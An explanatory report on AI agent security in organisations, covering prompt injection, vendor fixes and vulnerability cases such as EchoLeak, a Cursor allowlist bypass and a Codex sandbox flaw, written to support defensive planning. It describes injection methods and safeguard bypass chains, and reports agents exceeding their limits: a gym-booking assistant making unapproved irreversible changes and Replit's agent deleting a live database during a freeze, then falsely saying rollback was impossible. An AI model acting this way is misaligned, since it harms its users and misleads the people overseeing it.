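# Managing the risk of AI agents in organisations: security programmes and vendor fixes

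## AI agents in organisations and who controls each part

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and on its own it can only write text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code. With tools, a system that could only draft a reply to a customer can also send the reply and issue the refund.

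The term "agent" has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of leading AI developers. Most definitions, though, distinguish agents by whether the model directs its own process or follows a fixed script. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this test in its post *Trustworthy agents*. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses it too, so it counts a pipeline that runs several language-model steps in a predefined order as a workflow rather than an agent, even if the pipeline calls tools. An agent can handle more variety than a workflow but is harder to predict.

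A vendor is a company that supplies the model, the agent product or a component of it. A deployer is the organisation that uses an agent on its own data and systems. Most of what follows depends on which parts each of them can change.

Large organisations have taken up agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. The survey was run online and drew answers from 97 nations (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). It counted respondents rather than firms, so these figures are only a rough guide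 to the share of firms scaling agents. They also include organisations scaling agents in just one function, and the shares for individual functions are much lower. Among all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

The evidence on what the agents can reach is weaker. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports on a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, an industry group that promotes its own security standard. In the briefing, 80% of organisations reported risky agent behaviour, such as unauthorised access to systems, and only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The article doesn't give the sample size or question wording, so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, it would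 be surprising if most companies had complete visibility into software they began to roll out last year.

### One invoice through the loop

One example of an AI agent is an invoice agent at a manufacturing company. It reads the emails that suppliers send to the accounts mailbox and consults the ledger, the company's record of orders, suppliers and payments. It can also send email and make payments from the company's bank account. Reid and colleagues list invoice processing among the standard uses of such systems. Here, "supplier" always means a firm that sends invoices, and "vendor" a firm that sells AI.

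Suppose an invoice for $4,200 arrives overnight.

1. The agent product assembles a text for the model. It contains the company's standing instructions (pay an invoice that matches an open order, ask the accounts team about any other), a description of each tool, and the task of dealing with new invoices.
2. The model produces an output. This is text again, but in a format that names a tool and its inputs: open the newest message in the accounts mailbox.
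3. The product, which is ordinary software, recognises the format and makes the call with a login that the company has given it. The mail system returns the message.
4. The product adds the message to the text and runs the model again. Now the output is a request to look up the order number in the ledger, and the ledger entry joins the text too.
5. The amount and the bank account match the order, so the next output requests a payment of $4,200, and the one after that a short confirmation to the supplier. When an output contains no further request, the loop ends.

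Anthropic illustrates the same cycle (plan, act, observe, adjust, repeat) with an agent handling an employee's travel receipts. The expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly limit, and the agent, which has no information about the limit, pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. No programmer wrote a rule for this case. Similarly, if the invoice had come to $4,700 against an order for $4,200, the invoice agent might have searched the mailbox for an agreed price change or written to the buyer who placed the order. Agents are useful because they can respond without a specific rule, but this also means nobody can list in advance everything they will do.

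Two details of the loop matter for security. First, the model only emits a request, and conventional code with real credentials carries it out at the bank, so a check can go between the two. Second, the supplier's email ends up in the same text as the company's own instructions.

### Who can change which layer

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model runs under), tools, and an environment. A slightly different division works better for deciding who can fix what, because "environment" covers things that different people control. The invoice agent has five layers: the model, the agent product that runs the loop, the connectors to other systems, the credentials and permissions, and the company's data and business process.

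Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to a Linux Foundation body. An MCP server is a connector that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each server declares the capabilities it supports, such as tools. In MCP's architecture, the agent product acts as the "host", and it controls which connections exist, enforces consent requirements and handles authorisation. So a vendor writes the code that asks for permission, and the deployer or its staff grant or refuse it. The protocol does not guarantee that either side does this well, and the Frontier Model Forum says that security depends on "implementation discipline".

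| Layer | In the invoice agent | What a vendor can change | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that produces each output | Training, built-in safeguards, new versions | Which model it uses, and the instructions it writes |
| Agent product | The program that assembles the text, makes the calls and asks for approvals | Code, filters, default settings | Settings, approval rules, which features are on |
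| Connectors | MCP servers for mail, ledger and bank | Code of the connectors it supplies, and vetting of those it lists | Which connectors it installs, and the code of any it wrote itself |
| Credentials and permissions | Mailbox login, ledger account, right to make payments | How fine-grained the available permissions are, and the defaults | Which accounts and rights the agent gets, with what limits, and when they end |
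| Business data and process | Suppliers' emails, ledger records, the rule on who approves a payment | Almost nothing | Nearly everything, except what outsiders write |

The deployer has the least control over the model. It cannot retrain a commercial model, and the agent's behaviour may shift when the vendor issues a new version, even if the company has changed no settings. Reid and colleagues therefore want any agent retested after a software update. The deployer controls only part of the agent product. Red Hat cites software engineer Birgitta Böckeler's distinction between a "builder harness", which ships with the tool, and a "user harness", the context its user adds. The company in the example can rewrite its standing instructions in an afternoon, but it can't repair the code that parses the model's output.

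Control shifts towards the deployer further down the table. A vendor can build good permission controls, as in Anthropic's own apps, where a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". But the vendor cannot know that a particular company pays only forty suppliers, or that its finance director should approve any change of bank details.

How much a deployer has to secure depends on what it buys. Microsoft's shared responsibility model has three cases. A customer that runs its own model on rented infrastructure secures the model, the data and the application. One that builds on a managed AI platform still secures its own application. One that buys a finished product such as Copilot leaves the application to the vendor, but remains responsible for user training, identity and access, and the governance of its data. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* divides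 responsibility for finished products in much the same way, but also makes the customer responsible for the agents' identities.

Both companies are vendors and have an interest in where that line runs, but public authorities draw it in a similar place. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance directs its advice on secure design mainly at developers, and its advice on deployment and operation at vendors and operators jointly. This gives vendors slightly more responsibility than the Microsoft model, in which a customer might read "identity and access" as entirely its own responsibility.

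Some deployers are also starting to build software they would otherwise have bought from vendors. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it in-house with coding agents. If the manufacturing company builds its own ledger connector this way, no outside firm will issue fixes for it.

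### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the system as a user, which is direct injection, or the text can arrive in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool call result, which is indirect injection.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example of prompt injection in the blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system uses a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate hides text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has directed the recruiter's system without having access to it.

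This works because current models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. The invoice agent is in the same position as the recruiter every time it opens an email. Anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can write part of the model's prompt, and the model may then output a request for a payment.

### Three ways to the same wrong payment

Suppose the invoice agent pays $42,000 on an order for $4,200. The bank statement shows the same payment whatever the cause, but the cause determines who can prevent a repeat.

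The instructions that the invoice agent's model followed may have come from an attacker's email. In that case, all the conventional code worked as its programmers intended, and the agent was authorised to make every call. David C advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, which here are the mailbox, the ledger and the bank account. A vendor can make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but the deployer chooses which tools the agent has.

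The fault could also lie in ordinary code, such as a ledger connector that drops a decimal point or a component that lets an intruder in. The six agencies' joint guidance describes a hypothetical case much like the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because everything happened under a trusted identity. A patch, meaning a vendor's change to software that removes a particular flaw, would fix the tool but not the excessive rights, which the organisation granted "to reduce friction". The categories can also overlap. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a compromised tool is both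 a code problem and a channel for prompt injection, because whatever the tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads.

The remaining possibility is that the agent made a mistake without any attacker involved. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a forecasting agent that reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", which leads a purchasing agent to place rush orders for ten times the material. That case is hypothetical, but in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of a real one. An AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had only wanted a place in a class. The agency classes the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its literal goal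 in a way its user would have rejected. The booking system presumably had a weakness too, since it allowed the changes. The gym had neither supplied nor deployed the assistant, so a company may have to deal with the errors of agents it never chose.

An agent security programme is a deployer's standing work, with owners and a budget, to find, limit, test, monitor and stop its agents. It covers the risks that the deployer cannot leave to its vendors. Vendors do not claim to handle every risk. Anthropic writes that its safeguards against prompt injection, even in combination, are no guarantee, and it asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. The six agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. By that standard,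 nobody should yet run the invoice agent with its full set of rights. A company that wants to do so anyway needs to know exactly which safeguards it is relying on and who maintains them.

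## Why prompt injection cannot be patched like an ordinary flaw

The company with the invoice agent wants its vendor to fix the model so that a stranger's email can never trigger a payment. Programmers have had such a fix for decades for SQL injection, a flaw that looks very similar, but it relies on something a language model lacks.

### How a database keeps data out of its commands

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most business databases. Suppose the manufacturing company runs a web page where suppliers type in an invoice number to see whether payment has gone out. A careless programmer might build it like this:

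1. The program starts with a fixed piece of text, roughly "find the invoice whose number is", and an opening quotation mark.
2. It adds whatever the visitor typed, then a closing quotation mark.
3. It sends the combined text to the database.
4. The database parses the text. It uses the punctuation to work out which parts are commands and which are values, and then carries out the commands.

The database has no information about who wrote which part. If the visitor's entry contains a quotation mark, the value ends there, and the database reads the rest as a command. A visitor can use this to read or delete every supplier's invoices.

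A parameterised query changes the order of events:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the value should go, such as `SELECT status FROM invoices WHERE number = ?`.
2. The database parses this and settles what the operation is: which table, which column, which comparison.
3. The program sends the visitor's entry separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database compares the entry with the stored invoice numbers. It never parses the entry, so a quotation mark or an SQL command inside it is just a string of characters that matches no invoice.

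With a parameterised query, the database parses the command before it receives the visitor's text. The protection therefore doesn't depend on recognising attacks, and it covers those nobody has thought of yet. Programmers have to use parameterised queries everywhere, because a single forgotten one leaves the application vulnerable. But they can search the source code for queries they missed, and each one they fix stays fixed.

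### Why a model has no equivalent boundary

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text about the length of a short word. Everything the agent product assembles for the model, including the supplier's email, becomes one such sequence. From the whole sequence, the model computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

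The product picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The company's instructions might be tokens 1 to 800 and the email tokens 801 to 1,100, but the model processes both in the same way in the same calculation. A database can be protected from injection by having it process the instructions before it receives the data, but the model has no such separate step.

Products insert special marker tokens to show where the company's instructions end and a tool's result begins. Careful code can remove these markers from incoming text so that outsiders can't forge them. But the markers are still tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The model learned in training to give text after one marker more weight than text after another, and there can be exceptions to this learned tendency. Unlike a SQL placeholder, which limits what the database can do, a marker only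 changes what the model is likely to do.

Even perfect markers would leave a problem, because the invoice agent has to let the email influence its actions. The email contains the amount, order number and bank account. A sentence like "please use our new account from March" is both information about the supplier and a request. The web page's programmer decided in advance that the visitor's entry could only be compared with invoice numbers, but the company bought an agent so that nobody would have to decide in advance what each part of an email is allowed to affect.

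### How much the NCSC's argument proves

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued against treating prompt injection as another SQL injection. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it act only with the rights of whoever made the request, but that fix requires the program to identify the requester. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a model reads text from several parties and produces one output, with no reliable record of whose text caused it.

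He argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. Every current approach tries to impose that separation from outside, whether by detecting attacks, training the model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting what is data. These approaches can make an attack less likely or less harmful, but they cannot remove the weakness in the way that parameterised queries remove SQL injection.

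This argument is convincing for current models and defences, but it doesn't prove that no fix is possible. A proof would have to show that any system that reads free text and acts on it must have this weakness, and the post doesn't attempt that. David C mostly limits his claims accordingly. He writes of "current" models and says that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, although at one point he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. Researchers could, in principle, build a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, in which the data has no influence on the choice of action. It's unclear whether such a model would be much use as an agent, because the invoice agent needs the email to decide what to pay. Designs such as CaMeL avoid the problem by enforcing limits in ordinary code outside the model, but the model itself remains as easy to confuse as before.

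For a company choosing a product this year, it hardly matters whether fixing prompt injection is impossible or whether nobody knows how to do it yet. The distinction matters more for long contracts and for policy, where it would be a mistake to assume that the current situation is permanent.

OpenAI holds a similar view of browser agents, which read web pages and click and type as their user would. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. It added that the nature of the attack makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". OpenAI sells browser agents and would gain from a more hopeful answer, so the admission is credible, but it is a forecast and proves no more than the NCSC's argument does.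 The comparison with scams is a good one because people also receive information and instructions through the same channel. No company has found a way to make its staff immune to scams, so companies limit what one employee can pay without a second signature.

### What vendors do instead

Vendors rely on three main defences, all of which make a successful attack less likely.

The vendor trains the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a tool's result. The most intensive version trains the model against an automated attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains GPT-Red, an attacker model it keeps in-house, at the same time as a set of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for each valid failure it causes, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and still finishing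 their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI tested its attacker, GPT-Red, on a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red met all three of its goals: it cut the price of a stocked item to $0.50, had an expensive new item listed at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The vending machine agent is similar to the invoice agent because it sets prices and handles orders for outsiders.

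The training also makes models more resistant to attack. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Help Net Security reports that the rate was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. This is a big improvement, but a patch for an ordinary flaw would be expected to reduce a known attack's success rate to zero. Training lowers the rate for known attacks and possibly for similar ones, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attack in any particular email.

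Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

**Marking external text as data.** The agent product wraps the supplier's email in tags or other delimiters and tells the model not to obey the text inside. Ordinary code does the wrapping, so it happens every time, and a company that builds its own agent can add it at almost no cost. But the wrapping doesn't prevent the model from obeying that text.

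**Detecting attacks with a classifier.** A separate, usually smaller model inspects the incoming text or the agent's proposed action, and ordinary code blocks whatever it flags. The code is reliable, but the classifier makes mistakes. A strict setting catches more attacks but also stops more genuine invoices, and some attacks look like normal business messages. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

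Vendors combine these defences. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Some products also offer an "auto mode" with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack then has to get past two checks, which should help unless the same text fools both.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence that does very well against last year's attacks can still fail badly against an attacker who has studied it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Attacker Moves Second* by trying to break 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the scrutiny came from people who work for the vendors.

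Some of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model, and the others target prompt injection. The team used four families of attack. Three were automated: one used the model's internal gradients, one used reinforcement learning, and one searched through variations of a text. Each generated candidates, tested them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be relied on, rather than how much computing power was needed to break it.

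Most of the defences fell to more than 90% of attacks. The results cover all three of the vendors' approaches:

- Two defences that work through the prompt, one by marking text and one by repeating the user's request after the outside content, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- A model trained to resist injection had a reported rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks in agent tasks. Adaptive search reached 96%.
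- Of four detectors, three fell to more than 90% of attacks and the fourth to 71%. Combining several guardrails did not stop the attacks.

Another defence ran the model twice and compared the tool calls, which relied on the attacker not knowing about the second run. It failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know and 95% of the time against those who did. People still did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

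These numbers don't measure how often a real attack would succeed. The attackers got many tries and a lot of feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, which a criminal emailing the accounts mailbox wouldn't see. Most of the defences were research prototypes or add-on filters, rather than the full set of safeguards in a 2026 product. Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They also see some value in detectors, which block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy.

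The study does show that a low score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security. It also offers some support for OpenAI's method. According to Nasr and colleagues, training against a fixed set of attacks fails, and only training that keeps generating new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack used in the training. GPT-Red's training fits that description, but an attack unlike any that GPT-Red generates remains a worry.

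### Success rates for 2026 models

The newest figures come mostly from system cards, the safety reports that vendors publish with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. Both use a benchmark of attacks that the security-testing firm Gray Swan collected in public competitions. The tasks involve coding, using tools and operating a computer, and the attacks are meant to cause harm such as data theft or unauthorised payments. All the rates in the table are for indirect injection, the kind the invoice agent faces.

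| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, no added safeguards | 1 | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same attacks, public version of the model | 1 | 3.1% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
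| GPT-6 Astra | Same 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, automated attacker, no added safeguards | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same, with probes | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios | Anthropic |

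Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In the coding test, Claude Opus 4.8, the previous version, had failed on 7.03% of attempts, more than twelve times the rate for Opus 5. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), though the card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instruction.

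Choosing a vendor by comparing 2.0% with 8.5% would be rash. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one set of Gray Swan attacks and 27.0% on the other, so the sets differ in difficulty. Anthropic also tested its models without added safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them. The gap between Opus 5 and Astra is probably too large for the choice of attacks to explain, but nobody seems to have published a test of both models under the same conditions.

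Both Gray Swan sets are also fixed lists, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise in a study Anthropic cites on this point. Anthropic's coding test is closer to a real contest because the attacker improves through practice. But that attacker practised on earlier models and then applied what it had learned to Opus 5, so one trained directly on Opus 5 might do better. The test's attacker did have the advantage of practising on the scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking.

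Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, over 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company therefore can't judge the risk of an agent that works through a screen from the coding figure alone.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, since 0.977^129 is roughly 5%. The result is also weak evidence about attacks that the testers didn't try. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number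 that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found an attack success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The researcher Johann Rehberger later reported a rate of 60 to 80% for one targeted attack on a small sample.

Independent figures for the newest models are scarce. PromptArmor, which sells security products, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. These percentages do not measure a given company's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about OpenAI's. That chance depends on how many people attack the company, how hard they try and what its agent can do.

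### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each email has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The attacker would reach even odds after 139 emails, and a mailbox that takes invoices from anyone will accept that many. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5, the same formula gives about 33% after 200 attempts.

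Real attempts aren't independent, however. The table shows how much this matters by comparing the formula's predictions with published test results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
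| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 68% of scenarios | 33% of scenarios |

In every case the formula predicts too many breaches, mainly because an average hides big differences between situations. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in one setup out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average is 0.5%, as before. But after 200 attempts the attacker will almost certainly have breached the weak setup and will still have failed in the other nine, so the chance of a breach in a randomly chosen setup is about 10% rather than 63%. Attempts also resemble one another, so a trick that fails against a model will probably fail again when slightly reworded.

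This is only mildly reassuring, because a company doesn't know whether its own agent is the weak one. Also, at an average success rate of 0.5%, 200 attempts produce one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence only concentrates the successes in fewer places. In Anthropic's coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, all in 13 scenarios.

Attackers can also learn from failure, so their hundredth attempt can be much better than their first. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on tests of 15 models in which the attacker was the user and could rephrase and escalate over a conversation. The success rate rose about ninefold against GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the models did worse in the longer conversations, though Amazon's did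 better. Cisco sells security products, and the tests used jailbreaks rather than indirect injections, but there is no obvious reason why an attacker who can see an agent's replies to emails couldn't learn in the same way.

Anyone can also buy access to the model behind the invoice agent, build a rough copy of the agent and practise attacks on it. The company would then see only the final version of the attack. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but this applies only to attempts on the real agent. It also notes that a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. One attack can therefore affect many organisations at once, including some the attacker never targeted.

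Vendors can keep lowering p, and the 2026 figures suggest they will. But there will still be residual risk, the risk left after all chosen safeguards are in place. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. For the invoice agent, one successful injection could cost as much as the largest payment the agent can make on its own, and a better model doesn't reduce that amount.

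## What vendors can fix and what they leave to the customer

No vendor can yet make the invoice agent's model immune to malicious instructions in a stranger's email. But vendors write most of the code around the model, and they can usually fix flaws in that code properly. How much a customer can leave to vendors depends on what those fixes cover and how much incentive vendors have to make them.

### The case for relying on vendors

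When a product runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can fix what is effectively a single copy, and every customer is protected at once, including those who have never heard of the flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) puts the number of businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, at over 10,000 by mid-2024. If each business had to spend two hours on its own defence, the total would be 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work, and some businesses would still make mistakes.

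Vendors also see more attacks than any customer does. The manufacturing company might receive one strangely worded invoice and ignore it. A vendor that finds the same wording in 300 customers' mailboxes within an hour has good evidence of an attack and can block the message for its other customers. It can also use the attack to train the next version of its model, which every customer then receives.

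Small organisations have the most to gain from vendor fixes. A firm of thirty people probably has no security specialist, and may have nobody who knows what an MCP server is. Such a firm could hardly use agents at all if it had to run its own security programme for them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has argued since 2023 that software producers should carry more of the security burden. Its *Secure by Design* guidance, written with partner agencies in the United States and abroad, asks producers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be open about flaws, make senior executives responsible for security and deliver products that are already safe. Many producers publish a "hardening guide", which lists the settings customers should change to make the product safe. CISA would rather they shipped the safe settings and published a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of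 relaxing each one. An invoice agent built this way would arrive with payments switched off, and the company would have to turn them on.

The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves customers with some duties, such as demanding secure products when they buy. But the principle is sensible, because thousands of customers would waste effort defending themselves separately against a flaw that one vendor could remove.

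### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could make Copilot leak the company's internal data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

The victim didn't have to click on anything. An employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question for which it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal files. As Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it, the attack then got past a series of safeguards:

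1. A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the email read like a routine business request to a human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
3. The application loaded images automatically, so confidential data placed in an image's web address could leave without a click.
4. A policy allowed images only from approved sites. One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from other addresses on request.

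Microsoft fixed this flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images used in the attack from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Customers largely have to take Microsoft's word for this, because the only sign of an attack a user could have noticed was what looked like a broken image.

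This is the strongest case for relying on vendors, but the full repair took about four months from the first report. During that time, customers were exposed to a flaw they had no way of knowing about, and only general precautions could have helped them, such as limiting which files an employee (and so the employee's Copilot) could open.

Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak also blocked the routes for sending data out, but the model can still mistake an attacker's text for instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In each of them, the model read private data and an attacker's text together and had some way to send data out. Microsoft can block each route permanently because it is ordinary code, but someone may find another. How much data leaks then will depend on what the customer has allowed the employee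 to open.

### Cursor and Codex CLI

Customers have more to do when the software runs on their own computers. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can run commands on the programmer's machine. Approving every command is tedious, so Cursor offers an auto-run mode with an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking.

According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-22708, certain commands built into the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, ran without approval even though they weren't on Cursor's allowlist. Through prompt injection, an attacker could use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. A trusted command could then do something different from what the user had approved. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection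 still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the example of `git branch`, which normally lists the lines of work in a project. The allowlist made the attack easier because it automatically approved the command the attacker needed.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. The entry, published on 14 January 2026, scores its severity at 7.2 out of 10. CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, but that a successful attack would have a "total" technical impact. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the same entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that the score came from GitHub and that NIST had not made its own assessment.

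Version 2.3 does not protect programmers who are still using an older version. It also does not fix the general weakness of allowlists, which is that they approve a command by its name even though its effects depend on the surrounding system. Employers still have to decide whether their developers may use auto-run mode, and on which machines.

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and services a program can reach. The sandbox was supposed to let the agent write only inside the folder where the user had started the session. But GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains that the software could treat a folder path generated by the model as the boundary, so the model's output could change the limits meant to contain it. A separate restriction on network access still worked.

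From version 0.39.0, Codex sets the sandbox boundary according to where the user started the session and ignores any boundary the model proposes. This repair is as complete as a parameterised query, and for much the same reason, since ordinary code now makes the decision before any text from an attacker can affect it. It is probably the cleanest fix of the four cases here. An agent inside a correct sandbox can still ruin whatever is in the folder, so the customer has to choose the folder carefully and keep a copy elsewhere.

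Every version from 0.2.0 up to the fix had the flaw, and the advisory told users to update immediately. One programmer can do that easily, but a company first has to know who is running the program. It may well have shadow agents, which are used without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for security, so an old version could stay on a contractor's laptop for months.

### Replit's deleted database

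Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. There was no attacker. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze evidently existed only as an instruction to the agent. The agent's login could still delete the data.

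The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database. This was false, and he recovered the data by hand. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. A more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data.

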